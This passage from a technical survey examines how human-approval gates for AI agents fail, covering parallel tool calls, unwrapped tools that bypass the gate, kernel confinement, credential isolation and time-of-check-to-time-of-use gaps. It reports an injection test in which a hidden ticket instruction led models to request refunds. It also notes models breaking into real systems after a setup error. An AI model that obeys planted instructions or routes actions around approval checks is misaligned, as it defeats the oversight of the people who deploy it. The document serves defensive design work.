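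GPT-4o also put two or more consequential calls into the same batch in 9 of its 52 cases. This is the more dangerous combination, as in the example of the refund and the unmarked replacement order. Claude did this in none of its 19 gated batches, but that is too small a sample to rule out a rate of up to about 15%.

The benchmark's own agent may have influenced these counts, because it keeps only the first tool call of each turn and discards the rest. Khan recorded the batches before the agent discarded any calls, but a model that sees a history of single calls may be more inclined to make single calls itself. Discarding the extra calls is also a simple way to enforce one call per turn, which an agent framework without this step does not do.

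### Why a habit is not a guarantee

Khan concludes that current models tend to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. This order has been observed but is not guaranteed, because it depends on what the model proposes.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports the same habit in a very different setting. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all available by May 2026, wrote proofs about computer programs. They had one tool for searching a mathematical library and another for submitting code to be checked. GPT-5.4 made three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made two at once in 82%. No model ever submitted two solutions in one turn, although nothing explicitly prohibited it. Only two models combined a search with a submission in the same turn: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.4% of its turns and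 Gemini 3 Flash in 0.14%.

These results support Khan's description, but the task itself gives a model reasons to work this way, since it makes sense to search before submitting and to read the checker's response before trying again. Sending a refund and ordering a replacement don't depend on each other like this.

When two actions are independent, a model can issue both calls in the same turn. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each required two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, or merging code and announcing it. GPT-4o issued both calls in a single turn in all 500 runs. If someone had to approve the deployment, the announcement could go out before they decided.

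Khan selected these tasks because they contain two independent actions, and tested only one model on them. The 100% rate therefore applies only to such tasks and does not measure how often users request them. The τ-bench reference solutions give some indication, since they require at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. But GPT-4o combined such actions in only about one in six of its gated batches there, so a model may not propose two actions together even when a task requires both. For example, the agent may need an answer from the customer before it can take the second action.

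A deployer can also change how many tool calls a model makes per turn without changing the model. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, describes setting the number through prompts, either by stating it in the system message or by repeating it before each model call. A developer who wants a faster support agent might ask for several calls per turn and make leaks more likely without changing the approval settings. Hostile text in the agent's input can also push a model towards the dangerous pattern, so rates from ordinary tasks are not an upper bound on the risk under attack.

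*MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, enforces part of the order in software. It runs tools in parallel by default, but runs eleven flagged tools, mainly ones that change stored state, one at a time. This rule holds whatever the model proposes, provided developers have flagged the right tools. It prevents two writes from running at once, but does not make either wait for an approval. *MuninAI* argues for leaving new tools unflagged by default because a missing flag causes a visible error in testing, whereas an unnecessary flag only slows the system. That reasoning works for files that a test can restore, but for payments the shop would want new tools flagged by default.

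### What newer models do

The models Khan tested are no longer the newest, and GPT-4o, which produced the most leaks, dates from 2024. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured parallel calling more recently in *E-Bench*, giving twelve models tasks in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting application. Each task required changes to stored data, and a program compared the final database with the correct one.

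For the 265 tasks on which they compared all twelve models, dividing the average number of tool calls by the average number of turns gives these rates:

| Model | Tool calls per turn |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 1.9 |

The other four models made between 4.6 and 5.6 calls per turn, so parallel calling was routine for most leading models by July 2026, when the study appeared. The same Gemini 3.5 Flash had produced Khan's pattern in only 2% of runs. Both can be true because a model can make many lookups in parallel and still make each consequential call alone.

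Zheng and colleagues do not report how many turns contained more than one write, which a shop would need to know. Their tasks changed about 25 database rows on average, and most models finished in 9 to 16 turns, so some turns probably contained several writes. This isn't certain, because one call can change several rows. One published run shows twelve calls in a single turn.

Some agents now write a short program that makes their tool calls, instead of issuing each call separately. When Zheng and colleagues allowed this, the average number of tool calls per task fell from about 60 to 16, and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote code on every task. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that, on tasks with 7 to 48 parallel calls, writing a program was at least as accurate as issuing the calls separately for 13 of 14 models.

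Counting calls per turn would miss the danger in an agent that calls tools through programs, because a single call might run a program that issues a refund and then orders a replacement. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* also describes models that put two dependent steps into one program and supply the value linking them from their own knowledge, without waiting for the first result. In that case, the usual practice of reading each result before acting again offers no protection. A wrapper inside the refund function would still hold the refund for approval, because the program has to call that function to send the money.

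### What users have reported

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks for failures that users had met. The search began with a collection of 11 direct incidents, dated from March 2025 to May 2026. A wider search produced 130 candidates, and Khan read each thread and added two more. The resulting 13 incidents come from the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex:

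- Six concern work that ran again after a pause. In one, a LangGraph.js user reported that resuming restarted the work from the beginning.
- Five concern parallel approval requests.
- Two concern cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

The reports about repeated work and cancellation describe the same failures Khan found in the probes. The five reports about parallel requests are weaker evidence, because they concern how LangGraph matches answers to open requests. None of these users reported that a parallel action had taken effect while someone was deciding, so Khan does not claim to have found a sibling leak in real use.

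The number of reports also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs produced them. Most come from LangGraph's tracker, but it was the largest one searched, so they don't show that LangGraph fails more often than the others. The lack of a reported leak isn't good evidence that leaks don't happen. A staff member who rejects a refund sees the rejection on the screen and has little reason to check whether the money has already gone. If a customer later mentions the payment, the shop may blame the refund tool rather than the approval gate.

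## What makes every effect pass through the gate?

SoundGate stopped every leak in Khan's repair tests, but in those tests every relevant tool had a wrapper. A real company first has to find all the tools that need one. Suppose the shop's marketing team once wrote a tool that pays unhappy customers a goodwill credit by calling the payment provider directly. If the support agent uses it to send the $120, the money goes out without approval, even though the refund tool's wrapper works.

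The proofs about SoundGate show that the four properties hold if every tool acts only after a release. The goodwill tool violates that condition, so the proofs don't cover this payment. The gate never released the payment, but only because nothing submitted it. The model that TLC searched has no step for a payment that skips submission, so none of its 74.8 million states could have revealed the problem.

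*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a design for linking several agent safeguards, states the general proposition that if any reachable path to a class of protected effects bypasses the final checkpoint, the guarantee fails for that class, even if every other path is correct. The shop's wrapped refunds still wait for approval, and its gated e-mails are unaffected, but the shop can no longer guarantee that no money leaves without approval.

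Zheng and Yang define a class by its results rather than by tool names. E-mail, a web request, a browser, a shell command and a remote agent can all leak the same data. The shop therefore has to list the ways money can leave, which may include a browser logged in to the provider's dashboard.

An attacker has a reason to look for the path that the shop forgot to wrap. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The refund went out during the approval pause in all 121 of those runs without SoundGate, and in none with it. Hostile text can't give an agent new tools, so it can't create an unwrapped path, but it can steer the agent to the goodwill tool.

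### Wrappers, linters and kernel rules

Khan describes several ways to secure complete mediation. The first two depend on developers, and the others depend on the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program has to go through it to use the network or write a file.

| Means | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper discipline | Every tool that developers wrap | Any tool they forget |
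| Static linter | Direct calls to listed functions outside a wrapper | Functions chosen at run time, and code inside other people's libraries |
| Network namespace | All network traffic of the confined process | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| eBPF hooks | Outgoing connections and messages, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Files, local sockets and shared memory |
| seccomp filter | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Differences between one file path and another |
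| Landlock rules | Writes outside a permitted folder | Reads, and every channel other than files |

Wrapping every tool call is easiest when a framework invokes all its tools from one place, because developers can put the wrapper there. Otherwise, they have to wrap each tool separately, and a linter can catch some of the tools they miss.

Khan's linter, a program that checks source code without running it, takes a list of functions that have effects and flags any call to them outside a wrapper. It would catch a developer's mistaken direct call to the refund function, but it would miss the goodwill tool if nobody had put its payment function on the list. Like the discipline it is supposed to check, the linter depends on people not overlooking an effect.

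A network namespace gives a process its own set of network connections. Khan put the gate and a tool into a namespace that contained only the loopback interface, which a machine uses to connect to itself. The tool could reach the gate, but when it tried to contact an outside address, the kernel reported that the network was unreachable. Khan repeated the repair tests for all five Python frameworks inside such namespaces. Each framework again passed all its tests, and in each namespace the kernel blocked a tool without a wrapper from connecting to an outside address.

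eBPF can achieve the same without a separate network. It lets an administrator attach small programs to points inside the kernel. Khan attached four of them to the group of processes that contained the tool. Two check each new connection, and two check messages sent without first opening one. They permit only the gate's address. On Linux 6.8, the kernel refused all four kinds of traffic to other addresses, while submissions to the gate still worked. On some kernels, connections made through a newer interface called io_uring may bypass these checks, so Khan suggests blocking that interface as well. Khan prefers eBPF to a namespace where the kernel supports it, because it leaves the network layout unchanged.

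Neither network route stops a tool from causing an effect through another program. For example, the shop's accounting software might upload every payout file in a shared folder to the bank each night. A tool that writes a payout file into that folder would move money without opening a network connection itself.

Khan used a seccomp filter to close such channels. The filter limits the requests a process can make to the kernel. Without it, a stand-in tool could use all three channels tested: it wrote a file, opened a local socket to another program and created shared memory. With the filter, the kernel refused all three. The tool could still submit effects to the gate through a connection that the test had set up for it.

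A ban on all file writes is too strict for a tool that has to save a receipt. Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, can restrict writes by folder. In Khan's test, the tool wrote to its own working folder after a release, but the kernel blocked its writes to a shared folder and a third location. The permitted folder has to be private, because Landlock doesn't check for a release. If the accounting software also collected files from there, the tool could again pay without approval.

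The tests are small, but the kernel applies the same rules to every request, so a few cases are enough to show that the rules work as intended. The rules apply only to Linux. On other systems, a company would have to rely on wrappers and the linter or use the system's own confinement tools, which Khan did not test.

### From a silent payment to an error message

If somebody forgets to wrap the goodwill tool and nothing confines it, it pays the customer without approval and nobody notices. Inside a namespace or behind the eBPF hooks, its request to the provider fails with an error the first time it runs. The tool doesn't work until a developer wraps it, but no money has moved. A rarely used tool may not fail until months later, in front of a customer, but that is still better than an unapproved payment.

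A company can block all outside connections by default without changing any framework. Khan uses this to answer the objection that wrapping every tool takes as much discipline as fixing every framework.

That answer is convincing, but somebody still has to confine the processes. If the marketing team runs the goodwill tool on a server outside the namespace, the payment bypasses the gate again. The shop now has to remember a rule for each machine or process instead of a wrapper for each tool. There are usually fewer machines and processes than tools, and a company can build the rule into its standard way of starting a tool.

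The kernel rules also check only a request's destination, not whether anyone has approved it. Suppose the refund tool has a wrapper, but a library inside the tool contacts the provider while the tool is still preparing its submission. If the process is allowed to reach the provider, the kernel cannot distinguish this early request from one that follows a release. The rules must therefore allow the process to reach only the gate.

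Confining the wrapper so that it can reach only the gate creates a practical problem for SoundGate, which returns a verdict and leaves the wrapper to send the refund. The confined wrapper can't send anything to the payment provider, even after the gate releases a refund. Khan's confined runs did not face this problem because they had no outside dependencies. A shop with a real payment provider needs another component, outside the confinement, to send each refund after the gate releases it. That component is also the natural place to keep the provider's key.

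### Keeping the key away from the agent

As with the adapter in *Guarded Commits*, the shop can restrict the provider's key to the gate or to a sender that sends only what the gate approves. The provider then rejects requests from the goodwill tool, a shell command or a program on an unconfined server, because they lack a valid key. A service can also check the approval itself, so a stolen key alone is not enough.

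*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) gives the key to an adapter that sends the request only after rechecking the authorisation. The researchers tried this design in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. Stripe's records showed no payment from any of 30 attempts to bypass the adapter without credentials.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, likewise keep the service's credential in a proxy between the agent and the service. They warn against merely removing a tool from the list the agent receives, since the tool may still be callable.

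Network rules confine a process whichever service it tries to reach. Withholding a service's key protects that service from any process, so the two measures can cover each other's gaps. Withholding a key doesn't help if the service requires none, and Uchibeke cites a count of at least 492 Model Context Protocol tool servers that their operators had exposed without authentication or encryption. It also doesn't help if there is another key, for example in an old script, or if an employee's browser session gives the same access.

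### What papers mean by "non-bypassable"

Several designs for agent gates come with a claim that agents cannot bypass them. The claims sound alike but have very different support.

Uchibeke defines a pre-action authorization system as one in which, among other properties, a tool call cannot execute unless the decision is "allow". The proposed algorithm has this property only because Uchibeke assumes that the framework correctly calls the hook before each tool call. Even then, the hook can check a shell command before it starts, but not each request that the resulting program makes. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's warning that an application loses visibility once control passes to a subprocess.

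*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system designed so that no action can bypass enforcement. An executor performs an action only if it receives a signed permit for exactly that action. Fatmi, whose company develops the system, reports that all 30,000 attempts to bypass this check failed: 10,000 direct calls without a permit, 10,000 calls through a different software library and 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit.

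A second figure in the same evaluation is hard to reconcile with these zeros. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9987 with bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. By that definition, 13 and 7 of every 10,000 attempts ran without a permit. Fatmi attributes this to the test program, which injected faults, malformed requests and probes that never receive a permit. If the executor rejected those, they were not executions and the coverage should be 1, but if it ran them, they bypassed the boundary. In either case, the tests concern an executor that stands in front of the tool, so they can't rule out another route to a company's payment provider.

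Tong and colleagues make the deployer responsible for preventing bypass. The deployer must declare every credential, address and process that could produce a protected effect, and make sure that each path goes through the adapter or an equivalent check. Their inventory had 39 items, of which 20 passed, 19 did not apply and none failed. As a control, they made the same change outside the protected path with a key that the agent couldn't access, and it went through. They say the prototype does not discover routes missing from the inventory. The deployer must also raise a version number whenever credentials, addresses or processes change, and the system then rejects new requests that rely on the old version.

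Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, use bypass as a negative control, a deliberate failure that shows whether a test can detect one. Their suite covers 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings, such as payments and e-mail, for a total of 128 combinations. The full system stopped all 128, but 24 led to harm when mediation was switched off, probably because six kinds of fault, including a replayed permit and a revoked grant, depend on the last checkpoint in all four settings. The result confirms that the design needs complete mediation, but the effects were simulated, so it doesn't show that any real deployment has it.

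Millstone and colleagues list complete mediation among their trust assumptions. They say a company must block any tool their proxy has no description of, or control it in some other way. They work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a version of the system. In 3,621 trials with simulated services, the share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or change fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison. This is good evidence about calls that reach the proxy, but not about calls that bypass it.

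The version by Tong and colleagues is the most useful to the shop. Its obligation comes with an inventory, so the shop knows what to check. A buyer who reads the word "invariant" could easily conclude that nothing is left to check.

### What follows if the agent is isolated

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves what isolation achieves. In its design, a proof replaces human approval. The agent's owner and any other party first agree on a contract, such as a budget of 2,000 euros. For each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and, if it is correct, makes the call itself.

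Their main theorem says that the protected property holds in the world from the moment the contract starts until it closes, for every agent, including a hostile one. It has seven conditions:

1. The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. The description of each tool covers every change to the Airlock's records that can occur while the tool runs.
3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that complies with it, and keeps it there between the agent's calls.
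4. The Airlock runs one operation at a time, and makes a call only with an accepted and still valid proof for that tool and input.
5. The records remain a correct description of the world.
6. Whenever the records comply with the contract, the world they describe is safe.
7. The agent is isolated.

Isolation means that the agent can act only through calls that the Airlock makes for it. The agent must not change the world, the records or a running tool by any other means, including files, the network, shared memory or messages to other processes. Each tool receives only the input fixed at the start of the call, and what happens during the call must not depend on the agent's own computation. These restrictions also apply to every process that the agent starts.

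A lemma then removes the agent from the argument. Let *E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a tool with input *i* can take the records from state *s* to state *s*′ while agent α is running. Let *E*°(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the same change is possible while no agent is running. Under isolation,

*E*ᵅ(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *E*°(*i*, *s*, *s*′).

The proof goes through a run step by step and deletes the agent's own steps, which by assumption changed nothing that matters. Every other step could have happened without them, so the remaining steps form a run without the agent that leaves the world and the records in the same state. The shop can therefore study its refund tool once, with no agent present, and the result holds for any model it later installs.

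Ciliberto and colleagues also work out what fails without isolation. Suppose the agent finds the provider's key and uses it to pay out more than the whole budget directly. If the ledger doesn't change, it no longer describes the world, which breaks condition 5. If the ledger shows the overspending but the tool descriptions left out this possibility, that breaks condition 2. If the descriptions included it, no call can be proved safe while the agent has the key, and the Airlock has to refuse them all, unless the contract counts the overspent state as compliant, which breaks condition 6.

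The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the deployment isolates the agent. Developers usually meet this condition by running the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or keys. Ciliberto and colleagues allow one network route, to the company that runs the model. If that company also runs tools on its own servers, such as a web browser, the agent could use this route to bypass the Airlock. The theorem's advantage over the other claims is that all its conditions concern the system around the agent, so nobody has to predict what the agent will try.

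Isolation is sufficient for safety but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the tool descriptions cover everything the agent could do there and all of it is acceptable. For the shop, direct access to public product pages would usually meet these conditions, but a key that can issue refunds would not.

### Effects that pass through the gate and still escape approval

Complete mediation makes every effect pass through the gate, but SoundGate still releases a refund immediately if a developer has marked it as needing no approval. Confinement doesn't prevent this, because the refund goes through the gate and there is no bypass for the kernel to block.

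Some tools are hard to mark correctly because the need for approval depends on how the agent uses them. A general tool for web requests can read a page or issue a refund. Millstone and colleagues give the example of a software deployment that needs approval only after hours. Their system limits the damage from one developer's mistake. The owner of the data writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and an agent's developer can add restrictions but not remove them. In the shop, the finance department could require approval for every refund, and the support team could not remove that requirement, but the software can't correct the mistake if the finance department also forgets to include refunds.

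An approved action can also trigger others that bypass the gate. Suppose a member of staff approves a code change, and the company's build system automatically deploys every approved change to the live website. The build system uses its own credentials, and its actions don't pass through the gate. Isolating the agent doesn't prevent this, because the agent did only what somebody had approved. The same happens when staff approve a request to another company's agent, which then acts through its own tools. Uchibeke says explicitly that the hook does not defend against unintended side effects of authorised actions.

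The company can put a second gate in front of the deployment, or make sure that the approver knows what the first approval will trigger. For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues offer a more exact method. Before asking the provider for a payment, the Airlock records the highest amount that the payment could cost, including fees. For each payment *j*, the amount actually charged *a*ⱼ, the provider's limit *u*ⱼ and the recorded amount *r*ⱼ then satisfy

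*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

If the recorded amounts total no more than the budget, the charges also stay within the budget, including those that arrive after the contract has closed. This holds only if the provider keeps charges within its own limits. If a provider allows charges slightly above the limit, the Airlock has to record the higher figure.

A single action may also have several external steps. A card payment often starts with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. Khan treats these as two effects, each with its own key and its own hold. If staff approve the first and reject the second, the reservation remains on the customer's card until somebody cancels it.

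### Trusting the kernel, the gate and the settings

All these measures rely on software that the shop has to trust, including the gate itself. Khan excludes tools that exploit a flaw in the kernel or gain an administrator's rights, since such a tool could remove its own restrictions. SoundGate also has a faster version that runs inside the agent's process, so the gate is no longer separate from the code it controls. Ciliberto and colleagues use remote attestation, a hardware-backed report from the machine itself, to let both parties to a contract check which software the Airlock is running. This guards against a substituted gate, but not against errors in the genuine one.

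A sound mechanism can also fail if it is misconfigured. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes tests in which a setup error connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet, and the company's models broke into real outside systems.

Khan's Landlock test includes a precaution against this kind of mistake. Before the real test, a short program forbids all writes, attempts one and stops if the write succeeds, so a kernel that isn't enforcing the rules can't produce a false pass. The shop could check its network rules the same way, by having each tool process try to reach an outside address before doing anything else and exit if it gets an answer.

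## Does the approval still cover the effect when it happens?

Even if the shop has wrapped and confined every tool so that no refund goes out before staff approve it, the approval may no longer be valid when the refund goes out. After staff approve a refund, a supervisor may withdraw the approval, a colleague may send the customer a replacement, or the agent may change the amount. In each case, the refund would follow an approval that no longer covers it. People who install a gate usually expect the stronger guarantee that the approval is still valid when the effect happens.

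Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts on the old result. Human approval can make the gap much longer, because the reviewer decides some time after reading the case, and the tool acts later still.

### Five milliseconds between release and payment

The gap exists even when everything happens quickly. In this timeline, staff have already approved the refund.

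| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gate sends the wrapper a release for the $120 refund |
| 2 ms | A member of staff cancels the run, and the gate confirms the cancellation |
| 5 ms | The wrapper sends the refund request to the payment provider |

The release came before the payment, as in every run of this system. The gate also satisfied properties P1 to P4, because it released nothing after the cancellation. But if the staff member saw the confirmation before the 5 ms mark, the payment breaks clause B4, which forbids effects from landing after the caller has observed the stop. Khan calls SoundGate an admission barrier, not a transaction manager. Khan's statement that a late effect "cannot land after the stop is observed" is therefore true only of effects the gate had not yet released.

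The wrapper could check with the gate again just before paying, say at 4 ms. That would catch the cancellation at 2 ms but miss one at 4.5 ms. The gate could instead delay confirming a cancellation until every released effect has finished. The member of staff would see the confirmation at perhaps 6 ms, after the payment. This satisfies B4, but the customer still has the money, and a slow provider would keep the member of staff waiting. The service that moves the money has to check for a cancellation in the same indivisible step as the payment to stop the refund itself.

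How much this matters depends on the length of the gap. If a cancellation comes at a random moment in a ten-minute period, the chance that it falls within a given 5-millisecond gap is about 1 in 120,000. If the released refund waits in a queue for one of those minutes, the chance is 1 in 10. An attacker who can delay the wrapper can make the gap even longer.

### Why another check does not close the gap

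Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that no system can guarantee validity at the moment of execution if it decides and acts in separate steps. Fernandez calls such a system split. An atomic system decides and acts in a single step that no other event can interrupt. The proof constructs one run of a split system in which the refund, action *a*, goes wrong:

*s* → *s*ᴅ → *s*\* → *T*(*s*\*, *a*)

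1. In state *s* the refund is admissible, so the gate records the verdict "allow". State *s*ᴅ is *s* with that verdict added.
2. An outside event, such as a cancellation, changes the state to *s*\*, in which the refund is no longer admissible.
3. The system relies on the recorded verdict and pays. *T*(*s*\*, *a*) is the state after the payment.

In an atomic system, the refund either happens in *s*, before the cancellation, or meets a refusal in *s*\*.

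The theorem assumes that an outside event can make an allowed action inadmissible, that this event can occur at any point between the two steps, and that the gate cannot prevent it. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so one could object that Fernandez has assumed the result. The argument is still useful because it shows which repairs cannot work. A better policy can make the decision correct when it is made, but not guarantee that it is still correct when the payment happens. Fresher data can still go out of date before the payment, and a second check just before the payment leaves a shorter gap of the same kind. Locks and database transactions do work, and Fernandez counts them as ways of building an atomic system.

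The same reasoning applies to human approval. Fernandez's gate has a third verdict, "escalate", which suspends the action until a supervisor decides. The state may change during the wait, so the system has to evaluate the action again even after the supervisor approves it. Fernandez proves that escalation preserves the guarantee only if this evaluation and the action happen as one step.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found two failures of this kind in Agno, an agent framework that asks for confirmation of individual tool calls. In one test, the user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the reserve, and Agno 3.1.12 still made the transfer. In the other test, the user withdrew approval for a transfer by sending a new message, but the confirmed call was still waiting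 and Agno carried it out before processing the message. Both failures occurred in all four relevant runs with each of three models.

### Designs that shorten the gap

One way to limit the damage is to let approvals expire. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, such as a sensor network and a job scheduler. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later. Their remedy gives each approval its own lifetime, up to a fixed maximum:

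lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

If the shop approves refunds only while its refund budget lasts, and the remaining $5,000 is falling by $500 a minute, the method of Shraga and colleagues estimates that an approval will stay valid for ten minutes. The method cut the share of expired approvals to between 0 and 1.8%. One unexpectedly large refund could still exhaust the budget sooner, and the researchers call the estimate a heuristic, not a safety certificate. Their main experiment also used a fixed rule instead of a language-model approver, so it measures the harm done by delay alone.

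Changing the agent's own behaviour has achieved less. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises *Mind the Gap*, the first study of check-to-use flaws in language-model agents. The study combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changed state and the merging of separate tool calls, which reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

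In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch. In one example, an order authorised under epoch 41 waits in a queue while new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The final checkpoint compares the numbers and rejects the order. This works well for long queues, but if the checkpoint compares the numbers in one step and submits the order in the next, the epoch can change in between. Shajari says the strength of the guarantee depends on how the effect commits.

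Some designs make a step atomic, but the step ends before the effect happens. *APPA* (2026), by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, uses up the approval, logs the call and dispatches it in a single step. No other call can use that approval, but the 5 milliseconds in the timeline begin at dispatch. *ZeroGate* (2026) accepts an earlier approval of an exact action at a later admission check if the evidence behind the approval is still current. It lists non-atomic external effects among its remaining limits.

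Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately accept part of the gap. Their system fixes the version of the policy when a transaction begins and checks the action against that version at the end. If the shop tightens its refund rules in the meantime, the refund still goes through under the old ones. Auditors can then reproduce the decision exactly, but the check does not establish that the new rules allow the refund.

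### The five parts of a justification

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization. Under this proposal, a service would have to check, at the moment of the effect, that at least one complete and current justification exists for that exact effect. A justification has five parts.

| Part | What must hold when the effect happens | For the $120 refund |
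|---|---|---|
| Grant, *g* | The approval is in force and names this exact effect | Nobody has withdrawn the approval |
| Premises, *P* | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order record is at the version staff read |
| Dependencies, *O* | Everything that must come first has finished | The fraud check is complete |
| Binding, *b* | The request matches the approved effect | Order 4821, refund, $120 |
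| Eligibility, *e* | This path may still act | Nobody has cancelled the run |

Let σ be the current state of the services involved and *c* the exact effect requested, and write *x* for the pair (σ, *c*). A justification *J* is valid under these conditions:

Valid(*x*, *J*) ≡ Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

The last five conditions are the rows of the table. Shape means that *J* contains each required part exactly once. Trusted means that each part comes from a service entitled to supply it, so an agent can't write its own approval. Coherent means that all the parts belong to the same justification. The effect may happen if any one of the available justifications 𝒞 is valid:

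CTA(*x*, 𝒞) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ 𝒞. Valid(*x*, *J*)

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it always needs a grant and a binding. If two managers each approve the refund and one later withdraws approval, the other's approval is still enough.

A monitor called CommitGate first checks for a valid justification. This result is provisional, because the state may change before the write. The sink therefore repeats the check under the same lock, or in the same database transaction, as the write. In the timeline, such a sink would find at 5 ms that the run was no longer eligible and would refuse the payment. SoundGate's admission algorithm, by contrast, decides before the wrapper contacts the sink.

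Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every write in the sink's log had a valid justification when it happened. The proof assumes that no write bypasses the sink, that the check and the write form one step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. If the shop's policy doesn't mention replacements, the sink will pay a customer who has already received a replacement.

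### Two approvals that do not add up to one

The need for the coherence condition becomes clear when there are two approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, staff give approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then advances to version 8, and staff give approval 4 for that version. They later revoke approval 4, but approval 3 remains in force.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
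|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when staff approved | 7 | 8 |
| Still in force | Yes | No |
| Matches the current version, 8 | No | Yes |

A service that checks each part separately would look for an approval in force and find approval 3, then look for a premise that matches version 8 and find the one from approval 4. Both claims are genuine and current, so the change goes ahead, although no approval in force covers the ticket at version 8. In the refund case, version 8 might record that the customer has already received a replacement.

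The faulty check establishes only that each part holds in some justification, when it should require a single justification in which every part holds. Santos-Grueiro enforces this by requiring each claim to identify the justification it belongs to, so the mixed justification fails. If approval 4 were still in force, the change could go ahead on that approval alone.

The safeguard depends on the services that issue the claims. If one reuses an identifier or attaches version 8 to approval 3, a mixed justification can pass. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in constructed cases, so there is no evidence yet that it has occurred in a deployed product.

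### When the approval and the money have different owners

A sink can check everything in one step only if it controls all the facts. The shop's approvals are in its own system, while the provider controls the payment, so a lock in one doesn't affect the other. For separate services, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, in which the approval service checks the justification and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact effect. The sink uses up the permit in the same step as the write.

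Santos-Grueiro compared this with weaker checks by having five models send requests to a ticket service while a separate service managed the approvals. All 15 runs in each cell of the table had the same outcome.

| Last check before the write | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write |
| Ticket version only, atomic with the write | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write |
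| Approval and ticket, read by the client | Refused | Unauthorised write |
| Approval and ticket, reread in a staging step | Refused | Unauthorised write |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

The second row shows that an atomic check of the wrong fact is no help. The ticket hadn't changed, so its version was correct.

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because in all of these runs the revocation came before the approval service had issued the reservation, so the service could decline to issue it. If the revocation comes afterwards, the reservation still works until it expires. In a separate test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. A revocation at tick 11 did not stop the sink from accepting it at tick 12, though the sink refused it at tick 13. By Santos-Grueiro's theorem, if a reservation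 lasts for time τ and each clock is within ε of a common time, the sink can use it at most τ + 2ε after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, a refund could land up to 1.01 seconds after somebody had withdrawn the approval.

This result qualifies Fernandez's classification of existing systems. Fernandez counts one permission system as atomic because it issues and consumes single-use tokens atomically with respect to its own ledger. Single use prevents a second refund, but it doesn't let the sink detect that the approval no longer holds. A reservation closes this gap if "valid" means that the refund has an unexpired reservation, because the sink checks that in one step. If "valid" means that nobody has withdrawn the approval, the system is still split, and Fernandez's run applies to it. Fernandez's category "partially atomic", for systems that are atomic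 for some facts and split for others, fits this case. Santos-Grueiro says that immediate revocation would need either revocable reservations or a commit coordinated between the two services.

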